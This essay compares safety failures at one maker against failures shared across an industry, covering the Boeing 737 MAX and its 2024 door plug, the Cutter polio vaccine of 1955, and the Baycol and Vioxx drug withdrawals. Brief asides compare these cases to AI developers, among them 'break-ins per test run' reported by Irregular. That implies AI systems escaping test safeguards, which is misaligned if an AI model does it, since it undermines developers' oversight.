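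Foreign regulators changed their practice without waiting for a new treaty or law. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy. In September 2020, European, Canadian and Brazilian officials joined the FAA in London to review the proposed training, according to Good Morning America. The European Union's regulator ran its own test flights before it approved the MAX in January 2021, and China waited until December of that year. These authorities still cooperate with the FAA, but Boeing can no longer count on them to accept the FAA's approval of a new aircraft without close questioning.

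Airbus had to change very little, which was reasonable with regard to MCAS because its airliners normally have three angle-of-attack sensors and compare them. But Airbus had faced the same underlying hazard. In 2008 false angle-of-attack readings made an Airbus A330 pitch down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people, and Airbus changed its software. Revising the rule on changed aircraft could affect Airbus more, because the A320neo is also a new version of an old design. The panel recommended that the FAA work with other authorities on that revision, since they use similar rules.

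| Change | Who has to act | One design or a common procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sensor version of MCAS | Boeing | One design |
| Simulator training | Airlines that fly the MAX | One design |
| Limits on delegation and protection of delegated staff | The FAA and US manufacturers with delegated powers | Common procedure |
| Disclosure of safety-critical information | Manufacturers seeking US approval | Common procedure |
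| Closer foreign review | Foreign regulators, and Boeing as the applicant | Common procedure |
| Proposed revision of the rule on changed aircraft | Regulators, then Airbus and Boeing alike | Common procedure |

### The door plug of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing correct similar recurring failures.

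*Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) reports that Boeing failed 33 of 89 tests in an FAA audit of MAX production, and that the agency gave the company 90 days to produce a plan. The paper also found that the shares of Boeing's rivals rose around the incidents of that half-year.

The missing bolts were unrelated to MCAS, so they are not evidence against its redesign. They are better evidence of whether the broader remedies had changed Boeing's daily work. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself instead of delegating the task to Boeing's staff. This had not been enough, since an inspector who signs off a finished aircraft cannot easily see bolts hidden behind a cabin wall. The 2020 law had also told the FAA to make manufacturers adopt formal systems for finding and managing risks. The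 FAA completed that rule only in April 2024, although Boeing had already adopted such a system voluntarily. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported a disconnect over safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce.

Congress had heard about the factory years earlier, when Ed Pierson testified to the House committee in December 2019. Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, had warned his superiors in 2018 that pressure to produce aircraft quickly was endangering safety. In February 2020 Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered MAX aircraft it inspected. But Pierson knew of no production fault that had contributed to either crash, and the law that followed was mainly about how the FAA approves designs.

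After the door plug failed, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month and did not relax the limit until October 2025. It put no such limit on Airbus, and there was no evidence that it should have, because the fault lay in how Boeing supervised its factory.

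## The Cutter polio vaccine of 1955: one producer's failure in a process all producers used

In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, sold polio vaccine that contained live poliovirus and gave children the disease it was meant to prevent. Like Boeing's faulty door plug, the vaccine came from one company's factory, but Cutter made it by a process that every American producer used. The government withdrew Cutter's vaccine two days after the first report and tightened the rules for every producer within about a month.

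### How many people fell ill

The US government licensed six companies to make Jonas Salk's vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day scientists announced that a large trial had succeeded. About 405,000 people received Cutter's version, most of them in school clinics for six- to eight-year-olds (Nathanson and Hall, 1955, *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis Occurring in Association With Cutter Vaccine*).

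The federal unit that tracked the outbreak linked 204 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall reported in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* that only 79 of the 204 patients had received the vaccine themselves. Another 105 were relatives of vaccinated people, and 20 were friends, neighbours or other contacts. The unit counted a case only if a state's polio officer had confirmed the diagnosis. It also required that vaccinated patients had fallen ill before 1 June and relatives before 15 June. These cutoffs excluded most cases that were probably coincidental.

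Later figures differ from the original count. *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) gives 70,000 mild infections, 200 people with severe permanent paralysis and 10 deaths. The figure of 70,000 must be an estimate, since doctors rarely diagnose mild polio. The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the original count of 158 paralytic cases, some of which may not have been permanent.

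Some polio would have occurred that spring without any vaccine. Among children who received Cutter's vaccine in the school clinics, investigators expected about 5 cases based on rates in earlier years and found 35. In 40 of the 59 paralytic cases with good enough records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. According to Nathanson and Hall, two of the eight batches that Cutter shipped accounted for 31% of the injections but 82% of the cases traceable to a batch.

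### How producers killed the virus

All the producers followed the same basic steps:

1. They grew the three types of poliovirus in cells from monkey kidneys.
2. They filtered the fluid to remove the remains of the cells.
3. They added formaldehyde and waited for it to inactivate ("kill") the virus. Too short a wait left live virus, and too long a wait made the vaccine useless.
4. They mixed the three types and tested samples for live virus, in cell cultures and in monkeys.
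5. They bottled the vaccine.

Salk calculated how long to leave the virus in formaldehyde by assuming that formaldehyde kills the same proportion of the remaining virus in each equal period. As an invented example, suppose a millilitre of fluid contains 10 million live particles and formaldehyde kills 90% of them each day. One particle per millilitre is left after 7 days, and one per 1,000 litres after 13. These values form a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale. A producer could measure the live virus over the first few days and extend the line to the day when almost none would be left.

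The producer had to rely on the line because nobody could measure its last part. Time's *Medicine*, a report on the later trial, says Salk conceded that there might be too little live virus to detect after the first few days, but insisted that formaldehyde kept killing it at the same rate.

That holds only if the formaldehyde can reach every particle. Offit writes that Salk realised soon after the outbreak that poor filtration had left cell debris in the vaccine, which shielded some of the virus. If debris or clumps protect one particle in a billion in the example above, the concentration of live virus stops falling at one particle per 100 millilitres. At that level, about 1,000 of every 100,000 one-millilitre doses would contain live virus. A safety test on 10 millilitres would still miss it 90% of the time, while a test on 300 millilitres would miss it only 5% of the time.

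The tests used in practice relied on small samples, and the government did not fully understand these tests. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) acknowledges that nobody yet knew how long a laboratory must watch a cell culture before declaring it free of virus.

### The case against Cutter

The best evidence against Cutter was the record of its competitors. In the first month, 17 of every 100,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine developed polio, compared with fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the nearly 5 million people who received vaccine from four other producers. Defenders of the process could argue that it had worked well for the other producers.

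Salk took this side in a 142-page deposition for the trial. He did not openly criticise Cutter, but he said his own laboratory could make safe vaccine every time and other manufacturers could have done so in 1955. He also doubted that some of the stricter tests the government had since imposed were necessary. Salk had an obvious interest in defending a method he had designed, but his opinion is compatible with the explanation about debris, because the straight line may hold for well-filtered fluid and still fail in a factory that filters badly.

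Investigators never found out exactly what Cutter had done differently. The Public Health Service's August 1955 report on Cutter ruled out contamination after manufacture and blamed "inadequate inactivation", according to Time's *Medicine*. Surgeon General Leonard Scheele said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. The company's safety testers had trusted the vaccine enough to give it to their own children, according to Gavi's book review, *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*.

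### The case against the rules

The other explanation was that a company could follow the written requirements and still sell live virus. Before the 1954 trial, two of the first six lots that the government's laboratory tested contained live virus, and two more failed their manufacturers' own tests. Time assured its readers that such rejections showed "only that the tests are doing what they were set up to do".

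That reassurance depends on how many bad batches the tests catch. Suppose a producer makes 100 batches, 30 contain live virus, and the tests catch 70% of those. The producer throws away 21 batches and sells 79, of which 9 are dangerous. A second producer with one bad batch in 100 would sell hardly any dangerous ones. But if both send the government records only for the batches they want to sell, both sets of records will contain only passes.

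The 1955 rules did not require producers to report the lots they discarded, so the officials who cleared Cutter's vaccine could not learn from its records how often Cutter had failed to kill the virus. When the Public Health Service finally examined the experience of all the manufacturers, it concluded that inactivation "did not always follow the predicted course". Tests had found live virus fairly often after the date when, by the straight-line prediction, there should have been none.

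Officials had also relaxed their checks after the trial. In 1954 the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government had each tested every lot, and the trial had used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. The trial's good results therefore showed little about what Cutter would produce under lighter supervision. In 1955 the government released most lots based on the manufacturer's paperwork. It completed its own cell culture tests on about half of them and monkey tests on six.

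A second producer probably sold live virus too. In a confidential report, *The Wyeth Problem* (1955), Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall examined a lot from Wyeth Laboratories that schools in Maryland had used. The state reported 25 cases of polio in twelve weeks. Six were traced to a single child who had received Cutter's vaccine and 15 to the Wyeth lot, while the other 4 had no link to vaccination. Langmuir and his colleagues concluded that only live virus in the vaccine could account for the 15 cases linked to Wyeth.

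The evidence against Wyeth was weaker than the evidence against Cutter. Only two of the eight patients paralysed after vaccination with the Wyeth lot were first affected in the injected limb, and repeated laboratory tests found no live virus in the lot. When the same three investigators published their findings in January 1956, they wrote only of "strong suspicion". The case rate was also lower. Including contacts, there were about 11 cases per 100,000 injections from the Wyeth lot in the area they studied, compared with 50 for Cutter's vaccine as a whole.

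Offit's later work supports the view that the fault was shared. Cutter's lawyers showed the jury that all five companies then making the vaccine had struggled to kill the virus completely, and in CHOP's *Pandemic Flu, the Cutter Incident and Vaccine Liability*, Offit writes that all five had the filtration problem. The review of his book attributes the change in filtration only to "more than one company" and adds that other features of Cutter's production made its vaccine by far the most dangerous.

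Both explanations are therefore partly right. The evidence that the rules were inadequate is very strong, partly because the Public Health Service was criticising tests it had written itself. But the same weak rules applied to every producer, so they cannot explain why Cutter's results were so much worse. Firms that share a method can get very different results, as Anthropic's experience repairing its training tasks also suggests.

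### From a recall to new rules for everyone

The government at first treated the problem as Cutter's. On 27 April, with only six cases reported, Scheele asked the company to recall its vaccine, and Cutter alerted its distributors within an hour. A panel of experts who met on 29 and 30 April supported the recall and advised continuing vaccination with other companies' products. But they thought production and testing could probably be improved, and the government stopped approving new lots until it had reviewed its requirements.

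The inquiry changed course on 5 and 6 May, when a smaller panel asked all six manufacturers for their full production history, including failed lots they had never submitted for approval. Although there was still no evidence that any company's vaccine other than Cutter's had harmed anyone, the panel suggested holding back further injections until scientists had visited every plant. On 7 May Scheele recommended suspending vaccination nationwide. The failed lots had shown a weakness in the process before investigators recognised any victims of a second producer's vaccine.

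| Date in 1955 | What happened | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Recall of vaccine | Cutter |
| 30 April | Halt to approval of new lots | All six |
| 7 May | Suspension of vaccination | All six |
| 13 to 15 May | Renewed clearance of most vaccine already released | Parke Davis and Eli Lilly |
| 26 May | Stricter testing requirements | All six |
| 1 June | Renewed clearance of some vaccine | Pitman-Moore and Wyeth |
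| November | Extra filtration step | Producers generally |

The inspections strengthened the case for new rules. By 16 May, two manufacturers that had produced a long series of good lots were struggling to get consistent results. The companies did not welcome the new rules at first. A New York Times headline of 26 May, listed in the University of Pennsylvania's *N.Y. Times Index*, reads "U.S. Acts to Raise Vaccine Criteria; Drug Plants Balk". The next day, all six companies declared their support for the rules.

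In public, Scheele still described a narrower problem than his actions addressed. According to a 27 May press report in the Papers Past archive, he said the government had confirmed that all the vaccine was safe except possibly two Cutter lots. The final report on Cutter implicated six of the company's 17 lots, and Wyeth withdrew what was left of its own suspect lot.

Under the new requirements, manufacturers had to sample more uniformly, test much larger quantities for live virus, and test at more points, including a cell culture test on vaccine from the finished bottles. The government received samples of every batch instead of relying mainly on written reports. It also decided to turn the requirements, previously only guides, into binding regulations, and by July it had assigned a scientist to each of the six plants.

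The filtration step followed in November. A Dr Cox, who thought the killed vaccine protected people poorly, told the Chicago Tribune that formaldehyde alone had not been enough and that live virus had survived up to 42 days of treatment. Cox was arguing against the vaccine, but one would expect the virus to survive that long if something was shielding it.

The stricter rules appear to have worked. By the autumn, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under them, from any manufacturer. But the interruption also contributed to a shortfall in vaccinations. By early September, only 6.5 million children had been vaccinated, instead of the planned 20 million. In New York State outside the city, paralytic polio struck 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children aged six to ten that season, and 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated ones. If the same difference had applied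 to the other 13.5 million children, vaccinating them in time would have prevented about 2,300 cases of paralysis. This is a very rough estimate, since polio rates varied from place to place and the suspension caused only part of the shortfall. It does show why officials could not assume that a nationwide halt would be harmless.

### Not negligent, but liable

The best-known lawsuit over the vaccine came to trial in Oakland, California, on 22 November 1957, according to Offit's *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine* (2006). The families of Anne Gottsdanker, whose legs were paralysed, and James Phipps, who had a disabled arm, sued Cutter mainly for negligence and for breach of implied warranty, an unwritten promise that a product is fit to sell and suitable for its purpose.

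The jury added a written statement to its verdict. It found that Cutter "was not negligent either directly or by inference", but that the company had sold vaccine that gave the two children polio and had therefore broken the warranty. The jury awarded $139,000 to the children and $8,300 to their parents.

Cutter appealed, arguing among other things that the families had not bought the vaccine from it and that strict liability would discourage companies from developing new medicines. The California District Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). California already let people sue a food manufacturer without having bought the food directly from it, and the judges saw no reason to treat a vaccine differently. They thought the argument about new medicines might have some force if a vaccine had merely failed to protect, but little if it had caused the disease.

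A company is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken with the knowledge available at the time. Other manufacturers' difficulties helped Cutter's defense because they suggested that a competent company could have made the same mistake. For a regulator, who has to judge whether the next batch will be safe if the manufacturer follows the rules, the same difficulties were a reason to change the rules for everybody. The jury could therefore clear Cutter of negligence without implying that its process was safe, and the Public Health Service could change the process two years before any court had decided who was to blame.

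To win on the warranty claim, the plaintiffs had to show only that the vaccine had contained live virus and caused the injury, so a manufacturer that had obeyed every rule could still have to pay damages. Such liability gives manufacturers a reason to look for dangers that the regulations don't cover, but it can also lead them to stop making a product.

Offit believes the second effect was larger. He counts 26 American vaccine companies in 1957, 17 in 1980 and four large ones in 2004, and attributes most of the decline to companies that gave up vaccines rather than to mergers. The dates alone do not prove that the Cutter verdict caused this, since vaccines also earned thin profits and the wave of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine came more than twenty years later. In 1986 Congress set up a separate compensation system for injuries from childhood vaccines. A tax on every dose now funds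 it, which spreads the cost across all manufacturers' products, and families do not have to prove that any manufacturer was careless.

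## Vioxx and Baycol: deciding whether a harm belongs to one drug or its class

Cutter and its competitors were all making the same vaccine, but rival medicines are usually different molecules that work in a similar way, so when one injures people, it is not obvious whether the others will too. Two American withdrawals had different outcomes for related drugs. In August 2001 Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug Baycol, and the other drugs of its kind stayed on sale and are still standard treatment. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, and about six months later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that the prescription painkillers in the wider family, some of them decades old, needed a warning about heart attacks and strokes.

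### How regulators test for a class effect

A *class effect* is a benefit or harm common to all drugs in a class, usually drugs with the same mechanism. According to *Ontology-based systematical representation and drug class effect analysis*, researchers first used the term for a benefit, such as beta-blockers reducing deaths after a heart attack.

Regulators who suspect a harmful class effect start with the mechanism. If the action that makes a drug work also causes the harm, other drugs that work the same way should cause it too. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* points out that clearing any member of the class is harder when nobody knows how the harm arises. Regulators also compare how often each drug causes the harm in ordinary use. Trials are better evidence, because chance decides who gets which drug, but a class may have been on sale for years before anyone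 runs a long trial. A harm that increases with the dose probably comes from the drug, but one drug may look worse than another only because its maker chose a stronger dose.

A harm can also be common to a class and far worse with one member, as it was with Baycol.

### Baycol's death rate

Baycol (cerivastatin) was a statin, a drug that blocks an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. Any statin can occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle cells break down and sometimes cause fatal kidney failure. FDA scientists counted the American deaths from rhabdomyolysis that doctors and companies had reported for each statin before 26 June 2001, then divided them by the number of prescriptions. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, in *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004), give the results:

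| Statin | Prescriptions (millions) | Reported deaths | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baycol (cerivastatin) | 9.8 | 31 | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 99.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Simvastatin | 116.1 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 140.4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 81.4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |

At the combined rate of the other five, Baycol's prescriptions would have led to about one reported death instead of 31.

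Such reports are poor data because doctors report only some of the cases they see and may report more about a new drug than an old one. Psaty and colleagues accept that this makes a twofold or threefold difference hard to interpret. But Baycol's rate was 16 to 86 times that of the other statins with any reported deaths. Publicity about Baycol's withdrawal cannot explain the gap either, because the count ended six weeks before the withdrawal.

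Twelve of the 31 patients who died had also taken gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, which makes Baycol build up in the blood. In an experiment with ten people, gemfibrozil made a 0.3 mg dose of Baycol equivalent to about 1.7 mg, twice the highest dose the FDA ever approved. But the combination does not explain all of Baycol's higher death rate. The *ACC/AHA/NHLBI Clinical Advisory on the Use and Safety of Statins* (Pasternak, Smith and colleagues, 2002) reports that without those patients, the rate was still 1.9 deaths per million prescriptions, 10 to 50 times the rate for other statins. More than 60% of the deaths involved the highest dose, 0.8 mg a day, which the FDA had approved less than a year before the count ended.

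Bayer had sought approval for that dose because the original doses lowered cholesterol less than rival drugs did. The harm therefore came partly from the molecule and partly from the company's attempt to compete by raising the dose.

A later study avoided the problem of voluntary reports by using insurance records from 11 health plans. *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004) found 5.34 hospital cases per 10,000 patient-years with Baycol alone, compared with 0.44 for atorvastatin, pravastatin and simvastatin together. Among people who took Baycol with a drug in gemfibrozil's class, about one in ten developed the condition per year. The study found only 24 cases, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but Baycol was the outlier, as in the FDA's count.

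### Why the other statins stayed on sale

In Bayer's withdrawal letter, *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)*, Mac Carthy (2001) called rhabdomyolysis "a serious, potentially fatal, adverse effect of all statin drugs, including Baycol". That was true, but it also suited Bayer to begin this way, much as it suited OpenAI to call its own failure a warning to the world. Mac Carthy then admitted that doctors were reporting the condition more often with Baycol than with other statins.

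Long trials gave better evidence for the other statins than their low count of deaths did. In trials of four of them, 8 of 33,683 patients on a statin developed rhabdomyolysis, compared with 5 of 33,623 on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such trials had also shown that statins save lives. In one, simvastatin reduced deaths from all causes by 13%. If 150 of every 1,000 high-risk patients would otherwise die within five years, that reduction saves about 20 of them. Those 1,000 patients would need some 60,000 monthly prescriptions, which at simvastatin's reported rate would cause about 0.007 deaths from rhabdomyolysis. Even if doctors reported only one such death in a hundred, the true figure would be about 0.7, so banning simvastatin would have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

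Nobody had shown that Baycol prevented heart attacks. With five alternatives available, patients lost little when it disappeared.

Some people asked whether the whole class needed attention. Twelve days after Baycol's withdrawal, the Health Research Group petitioned the FDA for stronger warnings on the five remaining statins, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Our Petition To Require New Warnings on the “Statin” Family* (2001). Pasternak and colleagues, writing for two heart associations and a federal institute, advised doctors to consider the risk of severe muscle damage equal for all five.

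"Equivalent" slightly overstated how similar the other statins were. Lovastatin's reported death rate was more than four times atorvastatin's, and *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* (2025) still found large differences in reports to the FDA, with simvastatin the worst of the statins it compared. Reporting habits may explain part of those differences. They are small compared with the gap between Baycol and the other statins, and statins are still the recommended first choice for lowering cholesterol, according to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* (2025).

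### What Bayer's documents revealed

A lawsuit made public what Bayer had known. *Bayer is forced to release documents over withdrawal of cerivastatin* (Marwick, 2003) reported that a damages case in Texas had forced the company to hand over confidential records, and Psaty and colleagues later analysed the exhibits. Within about 100 days of the American launch in 1998, Bayer had received reports of six American patients with muscle breakdown or similar damage, five of whom had also taken gemfibrozil. Bayer warned against the combination in stages, but did not rule it out on the label until December 1999.

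In July 1999 a trial of a 1.6 mg dose of Baycol found signs of severe muscle damage in about 12% of patients, and a Bayer committee decided not to publish it. By March 2000 Bayer's scientists had concluded that Baycol taken alone carried a substantially higher risk than other statins. In one of their analyses, Baycol's reporting rate was 20 times atorvastatin's. Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer had given this analysis to regulators or doctors, although the court exhibits may not be a complete record.

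Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania defended Bayer in an article that the company submitted to the same journal. According to Science News' *Dangerous Practices*, Strom argued that doctors' reports were too piecemeal for reliable comparisons and that Bayer acted promptly once rigorous studies revealed the risk. This would be a good defence if the ratio had been two or three, but it is much weaker when Bayer's own staff had calculated a ratio of 20.

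The Texas jury cleared Bayer in March 2003, and the company later paid more than $1 billion to settle other claims without admitting liability. Neither outcome affected the case for keeping the other statins, which rested on deaths per prescription. Calculating that rate requires the number of deaths and the number of prescriptions for each drug. The equivalent for AI developers would be break-ins per test run, but Irregular has published that rate only for all its customers combined.

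### The trial that ended Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking an enzyme called COX, which has two forms. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach lining. Older NSAIDs block both. Vioxx and two Pfizer drugs, Celebrex (celecoxib) and Bextra (valdecoxib), mainly block COX-2 and were meant to be gentler on the stomach.

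An early warning came from VIGOR, a trial Merck reported in 2000. Patients on a high dose of Vioxx died or had a heart attack or stroke at about twice the rate of patients on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was helpful.

APPROVe, the trial that settled the matter for Vioxx, was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. It compared 25 mg a day with a placebo in 2,586 patients. After three years, 3.6% of the Vioxx group had suffered a blood clot, usually in the heart or brain, compared with 2.0% of the placebo group, according to NEJM Clinician. That is about one extra case for every 60 people treated. The clot rates did not diverge until about 18 months in, so a one-year trial at this dose might have missed the difference. Merck withdrew Vioxx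 on 30 September 2004.

Critics found flaws in the trial's statistical analysis, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* (2008), but the result held up. After at least another year of follow-up, 76 patients in the Vioxx group had developed clots, compared with 46 in the placebo group.

### One drug, three drugs or more than twenty

People who had been taking Vioxx needed another painkiller, and the evidence on the alternatives changed almost monthly. In November 2004 the FDA released a study of medical records that appeared to show that Celebrex was safe for the heart, according to Pink Sheet's *Celebrex Cardiovascular Safety Supported In FDA/Kaiser Study* (2004). In December the APC cancer-prevention trial linked Celebrex to heart attacks and strokes. Days later the National Institutes of Health halted a different trial after early data suggested that naproxen, which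 Merck had said protected the heart, also raised the risk, according to *FDA recommends limiting COX-2 inhibitors use*.

At least three explanations were possible: the harm came from Vioxx alone, from the drugs that mainly block COX-2, or from nearly all NSAIDs. The consumer group Public Citizen blamed the COX-2 drugs as a class in its *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib*, which asked the FDA to ban both of Pfizer's. It had a plausible mechanism, in which blocking COX-2 removes a substance that discourages clotting but leaves COX-1 making one that encourages it.

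Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), doubted this explanation in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. They accepted that all three COX-2 drugs raised the risk compared with a placebo. In the APC trial, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 2.5 times the placebo rate on 400 mg of Celebrex a day and 3.4 times on 800 mg, which looks like a dose effect. But a nearly identical trial, which gave 400 mg once a day instead of splitting it into two doses, found a ratio of only 1.1. Nobody knew whether the different schedule affected the result.

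Comparisons with older drugs were the main problem for the COX-2 theory. Celebrex did no worse than ibuprofen or diclofenac in a trial of about 8,000 patients, and another COX-2 drug did no worse than diclofenac in a trial of about 7,100. If COX-2 drugs are worse than a placebo and some older drugs are about as bad, those older drugs must be worse than a placebo too. If the theory was right, adding low-dose aspirin, which blocks COX-1, should also have removed the extra risk, but in several studies it did not.

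This reasoning is indirect, and the diclofenac comparison is its weakest part. Jenkins and Seligman note that the two groups of drugs overlap in how selectively they block COX-2, and diclofenac, a supposedly unselective drug, is in the overlap. Ibuprofen is a better test because it clearly blocks both COX-1 and COX-2.

### The committee's votes and the FDA's decisions

An FDA advisory committee of 32 voting members met from 16 to 18 February 2005. Pfizer planned to deny almost entirely that Celebrex raised the risk, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*. The members unanimously rejected that position, but most still thought the drug should stay on sale.

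| Drug | Committee vote on allowing sales | FDA decision, April 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31 to 1 in favour | Stays on sale with a boxed warning (the most prominent kind), and Pfizer to run a long safety trial |
| Bextra | 17 to 13 in favour, 2 abstentions | Pfizer asked to withdraw it |
| Vioxx | 17 to 15 in favour | Merck would need new approval to resume sales |
| Older prescription NSAIDs | No vote on sales | Boxed warning, and makers to submit their trial data |
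| Non-prescription NSAIDs | No vote on sales | Stay on sale with more specific warnings |

Ten committee members had worked as paid consultants for the drugs' makers. They voted 9 to 1 for Bextra and by the same margin for Vioxx. Without them, the committee would have opposed Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8, according to CJR's *Science in the Public – or Self – Interest?* (2005). The vote on Celebrex was too lopsided for the ten to have changed the outcome.

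The FDA removed Bextra mostly for reasons particular to that drug. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that its heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, because no data showed that the risk was greater than with other NSAIDs. But Bextra also caused rare and sometimes fatal skin reactions, apparently more often than similar drugs, and the FDA had received seven reports of deaths. It had no proven advantage over the more than 20 other NSAIDs on sale. Regulators had not condemned the COX-2 mechanism, though someone who knew only that two of the three COX-2 drugs had been withdrawn might reasonably have thought so.

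The committee had also voted 28 to 0 that the labels of older NSAIDs should mention the lack of long trials. The cardiologist Steven Nissen said, "We are worried about some of the other NSAIDs" (Landers, 2005, *FDA ponders future for Cox-2 drugs*). The FDA went further and treated the risk as a class effect of all NSAIDs except aspirin until better data arrived. Otherwise, patients might have switched to an older drug in the untested belief that it was safer.

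The decision was about where to put the burden of proof. It risked frightening people away from harmless drugs, but a warning is easier to reverse than a ban, and the drugs stayed available. Granting Public Citizen's petition would have been a more serious mistake if Celebrex turned out to be no worse than its replacements. Accepting the November study of Celebrex as final could have left patients taking high doses without a warning.

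### Why decades of use had not settled it

Some of the older NSAIDs had been on sale since the 1960s, but Jenkins and Seligman explain why those decades of use did not amount to a long safety record. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller or report it. Rhabdomyolysis, by contrast, is so rare that a case will make a doctor suspect a drug.

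Suppose a million people take a painkiller and 10,000 of them would have a heart attack or stroke within a year anyway. If the drug raises the risk by 20%, it causes 2,000 more, many times the number of deaths that led to Baycol's withdrawal. Doctors can't tell which cases the drug caused, so the increase would show up only in a comparison between similar groups. By a standard calculation, a trial with two equal groups needs about 65 heart attacks and strokes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk, and about 940 to detect a 20% increase. APPROVe was large enough to detect an increase of roughly the size it found, but most older NSAIDs had never been tested in a long placebo-controlled trial of any size.

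### The lawsuits against Merck

While the FDA reviewed the whole class of drugs, thousands of Vioxx users and their families sued Merck over what it had known and said about the drug's risks. In August 2005 a Texas jury ordered the company to pay $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest, without admitting fault.

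The lawsuits revealed facts that the FDA's review might have missed. In December 2005 the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine complained that the published account of VIGOR had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. They had learned of these through the litigation. The authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million to resolve government claims, some of which concerned misleading statements about the drug's heart safety. It also pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use.

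The Vioxx lawsuits could not show whether Celebrex or ibuprofen was safe. A jury had to decide whether Merck gave adequate warnings and whether Vioxx caused one person's heart attack. Hiding the risk would have been equally wrong whether Vioxx was uniquely dangerous or typical of its class. The FDA reached its decision on the class four months before the first verdict, and the trial it demanded from Pfizer was still running when Merck settled.

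### What PRECISION found

That trial, PRECISION, assigned 24,081 arthritis patients with a raised risk of heart disease to Celebrex, naproxen or ibuprofen. Nissen and colleagues (2016) reported that 2.3% of the Celebrex group died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The risk on Celebrex was 0.93 times the risk on naproxen, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.13. Celebrex caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems than either of the other drugs.

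The most important criticism of PRECISION is that regulations limited most patients to 200 mg of Celebrex a day, while doctors could raise the doses of naproxen and ibuprofen. APC had found harm at 400 and 800 mg. PRECISION therefore supports the safety of a moderate dose of Celebrex relative to the other two drugs, but provides almost no evidence about a high dose. The comparison is fairer than it first appears, because the average doses of naproxen and ibuprofen were also below the maximum.

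In the trial, 68.8% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug, and 27.4% left follow-up. When patients stop taking the drugs, the groups become more alike and any real difference in risk shrinks. On average, patients took their drug for about 60% of their follow-up time. If any extra risk applied only during that time, the upper limit of 1.13 would correspond to about 1.22 while on the drug. Dropout therefore weakens the result, but a doubling of risk like the one in VIGOR would still have been hard to miss. A separate analysis of patients while they were on treatment gave similar figures. Neither analysis can rule out bias if the people who left one group were sicker than those who left another.

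The researchers also relaxed one of the trial's criteria for success after slow recruitment, but the results would have met the original criterion. Pfizer paid for the trial and helped to design it, while the Cleveland Clinic carried out the final analysis.

At the press conference, Nissen said that everyone had thought they knew the answer after Vioxx, and that jumping to conclusions from a mechanism often leads to "very bad decisions" (Healio, 2016). He was right about Celebrex at moderate doses. But PRECISION did not include Vioxx or a placebo, so its result could also mean that all three drugs it tested raised the risk by a similar amount.

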